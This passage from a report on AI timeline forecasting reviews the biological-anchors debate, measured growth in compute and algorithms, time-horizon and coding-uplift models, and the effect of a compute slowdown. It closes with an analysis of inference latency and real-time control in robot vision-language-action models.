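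According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's extension moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. His model still depends on a compute requirement that nobody has measured, so doubts about the anchors apply to it too.

### Do brains and computers compare?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He compared it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, the power the brain uses. That mistake is obvious because people know how differently bodies and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computation just as differently. He saw no reason to expect them to need the same amount, since nobody understands how either one turns computation into intelligence.

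Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take an electricity-based forecast seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power, had started to recognise speech and images as its power use approached the brain's, and had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. He thought computation did fit this pattern. That pattern is a good reason to measure progress by computation, but it is much weaker evidence that human-level ability requires about as much computation as a brain performs, rather than a thousand times more or less.

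Karnofsky valued the method mainly for setting limits on the plausible dates, as the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates.

### New methods

Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, then 2021 methods were only about 50 times as efficient as 2006 methods, and 2006 methods with 50 times the computation should have matched the AI of 2021. Yudkowsky thought this plainly false, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. He expected human-level AI to come from methods nobody yet knew, not from more efficient versions of 2020 methods.

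In the discussion collected in Alexander's review, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that new methods mostly appear once researchers have enough computation to experiment with, so computation is still the best guide to when they will arrive. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, pointed to chess, where by one measure hardware mattered more than software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold.

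But Christiano added that the comparison reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015, which the old programs could not reach even with far more computation. This matters for Cotra's forecast because her requirement is also an estimate of the computation old methods would need to reach a new level of performance. If the algorithms of 2020 could never have produced a transformative model, no amount of computation would have been enough, and halving the estimate every two years does not correct it. The later experiments in which the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale suggest that this problem is real.

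Yudkowsky thought new methods would probably bring the date forward, since researchers had decades to find something better before 2050. But a new method might need more computation than expected, as deep learning did, and so push the date back. Moravec's forecast of 2010 had been too early.

Yudkowsky also noted that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away no matter when they write, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested this on a collection of past forecasts. The pattern fitted poorly until he excluded predicted dates after 2100, which left a median forecast of 25 years ahead. This is weak evidence that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date feels reasonable, and it does not show which of Cotra's inputs was wrong.

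### Does hardware do all the work?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more circuits at the same cost, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can afford almost any training requirement, even an absurd one based on evolution.

The table above shows how much depends on this assumption. If the price of computation stayed at its 2025 level, the 2050 budget of $510 billion would buy only 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and the requirement would be 150 times larger. Growing the budget by 3% a year could not close that gap before 2100. Better algorithms would not help either, because the model has already applied the full thousandfold improvement it allows for them.

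Alexander replied in 2026 that every forecast assumes some things will continue, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth. He argued that the model was still useful because it calculated a date from that assumption. By then, AI also seemed likely to reach human level before hardware progress stopped. His answer works for early dates, which require only a few more years of cheaper chips, but is less convincing for the original median, which needed another three decades.

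nostalgebraist had also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition paper. She had said herself that she spent less time on this input than on any other. It turned out to be the one that was most wrong.

### The argument over who was right

By February 2026, when Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reopened the dispute, a median near 2050 looked much too late. Alexander argued that the method had been sound, since progress had come largely from computation, as Cotra expected, and no new approach had replaced deep learning. He argued that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast close to current ones. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, though the change of approach Yudkowsky predicted had not happened. In his view, the odd anchors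 had little effect on the result because the high and low ones cancelled out, and keeping only the medium neural-network anchor would hardly change it.

Critics answered that this was no defence, because averaging many estimates reduces error only if the process that produced them is sound. They thought an anchor based almost entirely on worms suggested that it was not. They also argued that the approach had changed, since reasoning models had improved greatly by using more computation on each answer, while Cotra's model counted only training computation. Others responded that this gain was real but limited, because long answers soon become expensive, and that it was small compared with the growth in training computation, which had increased by many orders of magnitude.

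Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said he had once replaced the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked what the method contributed if it could give either 2030 or 2050, and suggested that intuition determined the choice of inputs. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part.

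In either case, the early dates are weak evidence for the biological anchors. At recent growth rates, choosing the short-task anchor over the medium-task one moves the date by only about three years, so a forecaster could choose a badly wrong anchor and still get a reasonable-looking date.

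## How the forecasts have fared and what a slowdown in computing would do

Cotra's median of 2050 came out too late mainly because effective compute grew much faster than she expected. Astral Codex Ten compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's later measurements, which John Crox compiled in a 2025 update of Davidson's model. Both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

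### Which growth rates were wrong

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is implied by the other two expected figures. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, enough to explain the whole shortfall in the forecasts of training compute. The error on algorithms was larger and accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

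Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's factor of 1.7 a year for image recognition, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can tune their methods directly against a narrow benchmark, but not against a system that nobody has built. The argument was sensible, but it moved her estimate further from the truth, since even 1.7 would have been too low. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image recognition, while language models still had many left.

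Crox's update gives a wider gap, with growth of about 12 times a year against an expected 2.5. The 12 combines the same threefold algorithmic progress with a higher estimate of growth in training compute, 4 to 5 times a year. The 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which training spending grows 1.9 times a year, algorithms improve about 1.2 times a year and chips improve only slowly. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give a similar rate, about 2.4. The 3.6 figure probably describes the early 2020s, when she expected budgets to climb quickly towards $1 billion.

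A short formula shows which of these differences matter:

**years to close a gap = log(gap) ÷ log(growth per year)**

A thousandfold gap closes in 2.9 years if growth is 10.7-fold a year, and in 5.4 years if it is 3.6-fold. Growth of 12-fold a year shortens the time only slightly, to 2.8 years, but growth of 2.5-fold a year lengthens it to 7.5 years.

The formula can also give new dates for Cotra's anchors. Grok 4, from mid-2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about 12 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy. The table extrapolates from Grok 4 to the three neural-network anchors.

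| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 10.7× a year | Reached at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 10^31 | mid-2027 | end of 2028 |
| Medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | autumn 2030 | early 2035 |
| Long tasks | 10^38 | early 2034 | mid-2041 |

These dates assume that algorithms can improve beyond the limits Cotra set, so her own spreadsheet would give different dates. They show that the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. At the faster rate, the short-task and long-task dates are only seven years apart, though the requirements differ by a factor of ten million.

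### The recalculated dates

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates account for only part of the shift to 2030. In Crox's update, these rates moved the date for full automation of the economy, including physical work, from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest came from a lower estimate of the compute required. Crox guessed that AI systems in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Counting up from the 2024 models, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The mean of 2030 allows for slower growth in investment and more cautious assumptions.

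Crox replaced the requirement derived from the brain with one derived from existing AI, so the 2030 date supports the biological anchors less than it first appears to. The new requirement depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

Cotra has revised her own view several times. By 2022 her median was 2040. She later joined METR, and in early 2026 she said that she had underestimated software agents in predictions only a month old, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. In November she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

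Most other forecasters were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
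| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, median) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters can greatly underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right about the economy, which is a reason for caution in applying this record to human-level AI.

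### Task time horizons instead of brains

Newer forecasting models set the requirement by extrapolating from what AI systems can already do. Most use METR's task time horizon, at either the usual 50% success rate or a stricter 80%.

Time horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and have since doubled about every four months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of their computing.

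The best-known model built on this trend is the AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The user picks the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model extrapolates the trend to find the effective compute required to reach that horizon, then uses projected growth in chips and algorithms to estimate the date. It then simulates how AI takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

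This method relies on measured performance at work that matters for AI development, so forecasters don't have to guess how many FLOP it takes to match a synapse or whether brains and computers are comparable at all. But they still have to decide how long a horizon is enough. Kokotajlo has wondered whether it is one month at 80% reliability or a hundred years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

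Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Kokotajlo therefore prefers a curve that grows faster than exponentially. With his December 2025 settings, switching to a plain exponential moved the forecast date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

Equal steps on METR's graph of AI time horizons need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

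Wiblin adds in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the people METR times are new to the code they work on. An employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, which would make the AI's horizon look much shorter. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate at its horizon always completes about a third of the tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle third.

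The largest doubt is whether progress on well-specified software tasks carries over to other work. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. These records cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over different kinds of work as models improve, but they are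 still closer than a benchmark to what the forecasts are about.

Partly because of these doubts, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder in August 2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group likes best, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

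**doublings needed = log2 [ (uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1) ]**

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Today's uplift is very uncertain. One METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only about a year. The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

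### If computing slows down

Because a time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, a slowdown in computing should also slow the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues worked out by how much. They start by assuming that the horizon is some function of effective compute:

**time horizon = F(training compute × algorithmic gain)**

Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. With growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale, so that they add:

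**growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)**

In their model of research, algorithms improve at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of the computing spent on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research computing, both grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes:

**growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute**

From 2019 to 2025, both compute and horizons grew at steady rates, which implies that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale also halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growth fell from 3.3 times a year to 1.8, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen.

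If ε is constant, a logarithmic plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models that share the same methods, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and tests. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, leaving the largest short of data. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

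The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out other theories. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models' horizons less carefully than METR usually does.

OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, which run to 2030, show growth slowing from about 2028. A forecast based on these projections has AI reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

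The delay is longer when the required reliability is higher, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. In an invented example, horizons double every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. A 50% horizon that starts at two hours needs 6.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. It completes 5.1 before the slowdown and gets there about nine months later than it would have without the slowdown. An 80% horizon that starts at 25 minutes needs 8.6 doublings and gets there two years late.

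When the researchers instead let the slope keep falling as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by 45%, rather than 50%.

The dates are somewhat outdated because the baseline assumes a doubling every seven months, while the recent pace is one every four months. At that pace, the model in the invented case would go through nine doublings in its first three years and pass both goals before the slowdown began. A compute slowdown late in the decade would then matter mainly for tasks much longer than a month.

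### Can AI replace the missing chips?

In the slowdown analysis, only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so a company that added millions of AI researchers but no chips would not make progress any faster. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms and each improvement speeds up the next, without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

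METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence against the assumption. Its investigators spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its research. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a general capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributes most of it to AI.

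A single jump in model size no longer explains the acceleration well. In July, Wiblin suggested that it could explain the first signs, because Anthropic's Mythos model was probably several times larger than its predecessors and progress seemed to return to its old rate afterwards. But METR's estimate includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, and these continued to improve at the faster rate. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

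The finding undermines the idea that AI labour adds nothing, but Anthropic's computing was growing throughout the speedup. It is harder to say what AI researchers could do if chips became scarce. Wiblin mentions a researcher who can now do in an afternoon some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago, thanks largely to shared code. That gain in productivity only kept AI progress roughly steady, perhaps because the remaining problems got harder.

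The dates depend heavily on the answer. The table shows how long a thousandfold gap takes to close if the growth of training compute slows from a factor of 3.6 a year to 1.9, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption about algorithms | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2.9 |
| Slow down along with compute | 1.9× | 1.7× | 5.8 |
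| Keep their pace | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4.0 |
| AI doubles their pace | 1.9× | 9.0× | 2.4 |

In the last case the gap closes sooner than it would have without a slowdown.

### The case for several decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the median date for automating all remote work around 2045. He sees no measured trend that leads to full automation within a few years. He thinks revenue is the best trend to extrapolate, because it reflects work that customers pay for. Wages for remote work total roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but such growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

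Erdil also doubts that AI can speed itself up much with software alone. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, experiments need chips, and many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months while the stock of chips at most doubled.

His last argument concerns the cost of running AI. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic but by less than ten at tasks such as researching a report. The computers' advantage should keep shrinking as they take on work that brains do well. He therefore expects AI to need about as much computing as the people it replaces. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all human brains together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, while Nvidia's data-center chips totaled only 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s by the end of 2024.

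The revenue argument has fared badly so far. Erdil put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. Wiblin also cites a Redwood Research analysis in which AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, a share that held steady as the tasks got longer. This is only a partial answer, because METR's tasks are the well-specified software tasks that suit AI best.

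The comparison with brains holds up better. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If that stock grew 2.5 times a year, it would match all human brains around 2033. Sustaining that growth while price-performance improves 1.49 times a year would require annual spending to rise almost fortyfold, from the roughly $600 billion Wiblin gives for 2026 to more than $20 trillion. Erdil considered $10 trillion generous. So if AI needs as much computing as a brain for each worker it replaces, replacing all remote workers by the early 2030s looks unaffordable. Automating AI research would take far fewer chips, which is why the possibility of AI speeding up its own development matters so much to this disagreement.

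### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecast dates. Its December 2025 model put the automated coder three to five years later than its earlier model, mostly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) made a much larger change in November, in response to METR's report on Anthropic. All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027.

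The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they infer from METR's report, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the group's most aggressive. That is a good reason to change the forecast and also a reason to trust the model less. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecast moved in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

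Other forecasters still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, contrasts the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters whose median forecast is 2050. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

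| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | median about 2045 |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | Beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | median 2050 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | plausible in 2028, possibly mid-2030s |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
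| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ. An AI that automates research at one company could arrive years before one that does nearly all desk work at a competitive price. The date of each forecast also matters, since the LEAP panel answered before METR's report. Todd found that the panel had underestimated the pace of progress on several earlier questions. Lifland and colleagues assume that no government or company deliberately slows development, so their dates are for what is technically possible. Every milestone in the table leaves out physical work, apart from Hassabis's AGI, which is not precisely defined.

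## Why robots must compute in real time and what this costs

A robot has to finish its computing before the scene in front of it changes, so a larger training budget isn't enough for physical work. Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their controllers often carry out 50 small movements a second, one every 20 milliseconds, and even a small model usually takes longer than that to produce an output.

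### One control cycle

A widely used example is π0, a model with 2.7 billion parameters from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) analyses its cycle on a robot with two arms and three cameras. Each camera takes a picture, which an image encoder turns into 256 tokens. A language model processes the resulting 768 tokens together with about 32 tokens of instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten passes into a usable sequence.

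That sequence is an action chunk, in this case 50 movements lasting one second. The controller carries them out one by one, often switching to a new chunk halfway through. Chunks let a slow model drive a fast controller, since one or two inferences a second are enough to keep the arms moving. But the robot can't respond to anything new until the next chunk arrives.

### Waiting, or acting on old information

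The simplest robots finish a chunk of actions, stop, and wait for the next one. Physical Intelligence ran its early models this way. According to the company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), the pauses slow the robot down and also make it move in a way the model wasn't trained on, because the training demonstrations contain no such pauses.

The alternative is asynchronous inference, in which the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The new chunk is therefore based on an image taken before the arm moved on. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) give the example of an arm that is passing over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes under it. Switching halfway would jerk the arm, and averaging the two paths could steer it into the obstacle. When they tried averaging on real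 robots with 100 milliseconds of added delay, the arms shook so much that they triggered the safety stop.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long a robot takes to react to a sudden event. Let L be the time for one inference, including any network delay, and D the time the robot spends moving before it switches chunks:

**if the robot waits: reaction time is between L and 2L + D**

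**if it computes while moving: between L and L + D**

The reaction time is shortest when the event happens just before the camera takes a picture, and longest when it happens just after. With L at 80 milliseconds and D at 100, the average is 170 milliseconds for the robot that waits and 130 for the one that overlaps the two steps. Overlapping therefore saves only half the inference time on average. To react much faster, a robot needs a shorter L or a shorter D.

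### The latency budget

A model with 3 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics chip, reads about 1 terabyte a second, so it can read the whole model once in about 6 milliseconds. Reading alone would fit easily into 20 milliseconds, but each pass over the images also involves a lot of arithmetic, and the action expert has to run ten times.

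The table breaks down the budget for π0 on an RTX 4090. The reading and arithmetic columns are simple estimates from the parameter counts, the token count and the chip's peak of 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The last column comes from the more detailed calculation by Jiang and colleagues.

| Stage | Parameters | Reading | Arithmetic | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.4 billion | 0.8 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
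| Language model | 2.0 billion | 3.9 ms | 19 ms | 19.8 ms |
| Action expert, ten passes | 0.3 billion | 5.8 ms | 1.8 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Total | 2.7 billion | | | 31 ms |

The chip's arithmetic speed determines how long it takes to process the images and the instruction, because the chip uses each parameter for hundreds of tokens at once. The action expert handles only 50 tokens, and the chip has to reload its parameters for every pass, so the time depends on how fast it can read them from memory.

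Real robots take several times longer than this minimum. Physical Intelligence measured the delay in a mobile robot whose model, the later π0.5, ran on a separate computer over a wired connection. The model took 97 milliseconds, the network 21, resizing the images 11 and everything else about 10. The total was 139 milliseconds, long enough for the controller to make seven movements. A robot fixed in place took 108 milliseconds.

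Jiang and colleagues calculate that the time grows roughly in proportion to model size. A model ten times larger would need 60 milliseconds just to read its parameters once, and about 310 milliseconds for the whole cycle. It also wouldn't fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. If the mobile robot's 97 milliseconds also grew tenfold, the total delay would be about a second, and the robot would use up a whole chunk before the next one arrived.

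### Model size and control rate

The need for real-time control limited the size of early robot models. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) held DeepMind's Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot in real time, which it did at 20 movements a second when stacking blocks. They expected better hardware to allow larger models.

Gato generated each movement one number at a time, as a language model generates words. Google's *RT-1* (2022) tested that approach and dropped it, reporting that it raised inference time from 15 to 36 milliseconds without significantly affecting performance.

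Google's next model, RT-2, was far larger. *RT-2* (2023) gives a control rate of 1 to 3 times a second for the 55-billion-parameter version and about 5 times a second for the 5-billion version. No computer that fits on a robot could run the larger version, so Google ran it in the cloud on several of its own chips. The larger version had eleven times as many parameters, but its control rate was only two to five times lower, perhaps because the cloud service could spread it over more chips.

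Models have since begun to output actions in chunks, so a robot's control rate no longer has to match its model's inference rate. Parameter count has also become a poor guide to speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, and on a comparable AMD chip. On the Thor, one inference took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation on either machine. The number of steps a model had to take one after another mattered more. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes out its movements as 208 separate tokens, while Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 refines a whole chunk at once. VLA-0 is only a fifth larger than GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long.

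Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, further weaken the link between size and speed. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same action expert to language models of different sizes. The robot model took 115 milliseconds per chunk with 2 billion parameters and 216 milliseconds with 552 billion. The larger version ran only the first half of its language model's layers and needed four Nvidia H200 chips instead of one. The action expert took about 70 milliseconds in both versions.

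The large model controlled the robot better despite its extra delay. In tests on a real robot, it plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the small model. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but the result suggests that a smaller model's faster reactions don't always make up for its worse control. Delay matters less here than in catching a ball, because the charger stays still while the robot computes.

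### Hiding the delay

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues developed at Physical Intelligence, makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. If inference takes as long as six movements, the robot will carry out the next six movements of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the program fixes those six in advance. The action expert then fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. It also stays close to the old chunk's later movements, but less closely the further ahead they are, so that the robot can respond to the new picture.

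The researchers tested this on six tasks, including folding laundry and lighting a candle with a match, for a total of 28 hours of robot time. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay didn't slow the robots down. Robots that waited for each chunk, by contrast, became steadily slower as the delay grew. They also made more mistakes, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from their times.

The method has two drawbacks. It raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. A later version, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), avoids this increase by training the model to continue from fixed movements. The delay also can't exceed half the length of a chunk, or the old chunk runs out too early. For a one-second chunk the limit is half a second, so the tenfold larger model in the budget above would need faster hardware or longer chunks.

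*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with the old information more directly. The robot's movements until the next chunk starts are already set, so the program adds them to the arm's present position and gives the model the result. The model can then plan from where the arm will be, although the program still can't predict where a ball will be. Models tend to ignore the position they are given and rely on the images, so the researchers trained theirs on examples that pair the same image with several later positions of the arm, each with the movements that should follow.

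On an H100, this cut the longest reaction time from 546 to 46 milliseconds, a factor of 11.8. (A news article, MIT EECS's *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead*, puts the gain at more than 30-fold, which is well above anything in the paper's measurements.) Most of the gain comes from the comparison with a robot that moves for half a second between pictures, while the other starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends. With L at 23.2 milliseconds, the formulas give:

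**500 + 2 × 23.2 = 546 ms, against 2 × 23.2 = 46 ms**

A robot that waits could also take pictures more often. If it made only two movements between inferences, its longest reaction time would be 86 milliseconds, but it would stand still more than a third of the time. The figures also leave out network delay. Adding the mobile robot's 42 milliseconds of network delay, image resizing and other overhead would reduce the factor from 11.8 to about 5.

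Even so, faster reactions made new tasks possible. A robot returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves with the VLASH method, and none with waiting, plain asynchronous inference or real-time chunking. In all four cases, π0.5 ran on a laptop.

Lu and colleagues instead shorten the time until the first movement. They found that the first few movements of a chunk are easier to predict than later ones and need less refinement. Their method, FASTER, finishes the first movement in one pass instead of ten and sends it to the robot immediately, while the action expert continues to refine the rest.

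This helps more when the action expert takes up a larger share of the model's computing time. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, the wait for the first movement fell only from 80 to 62 milliseconds, because most of that time goes to processing the images and the instruction. For X-VLA, where the action expert takes a larger share, the wait fell from 400 to 129 milliseconds on the slower RTX 4060, and the average reaction time fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds. The quicker method may make the movements slightly less accurate.

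### Faster software and smaller models

Much of the delay in current robots comes from inefficient software. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports that a set of software changes, mainly merging many small operations into a few larger ones, raised the π0.5 model from 2.2 to 21.2 inferences a second on the same A100 chip. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a model like π0 to process 30 camera frames a second on one consumer chip. Their robot reacted in under 200 milliseconds and caught a falling pen every time, about as well as an average person in the same test.

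*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) found that storing each parameter in fewer bits often doesn't make a model faster, even though the chip has less to read. Compressed versions of two robot models used a half to a third of the memory but ran 1.06 to 1.58 times slower on an H100 with standard software. The compression methods it tested on π0.5 apply to the language model and image encoder, where arithmetic limits the speed. They leave the action expert uncompressed, although it takes 63% of the chip's working time.

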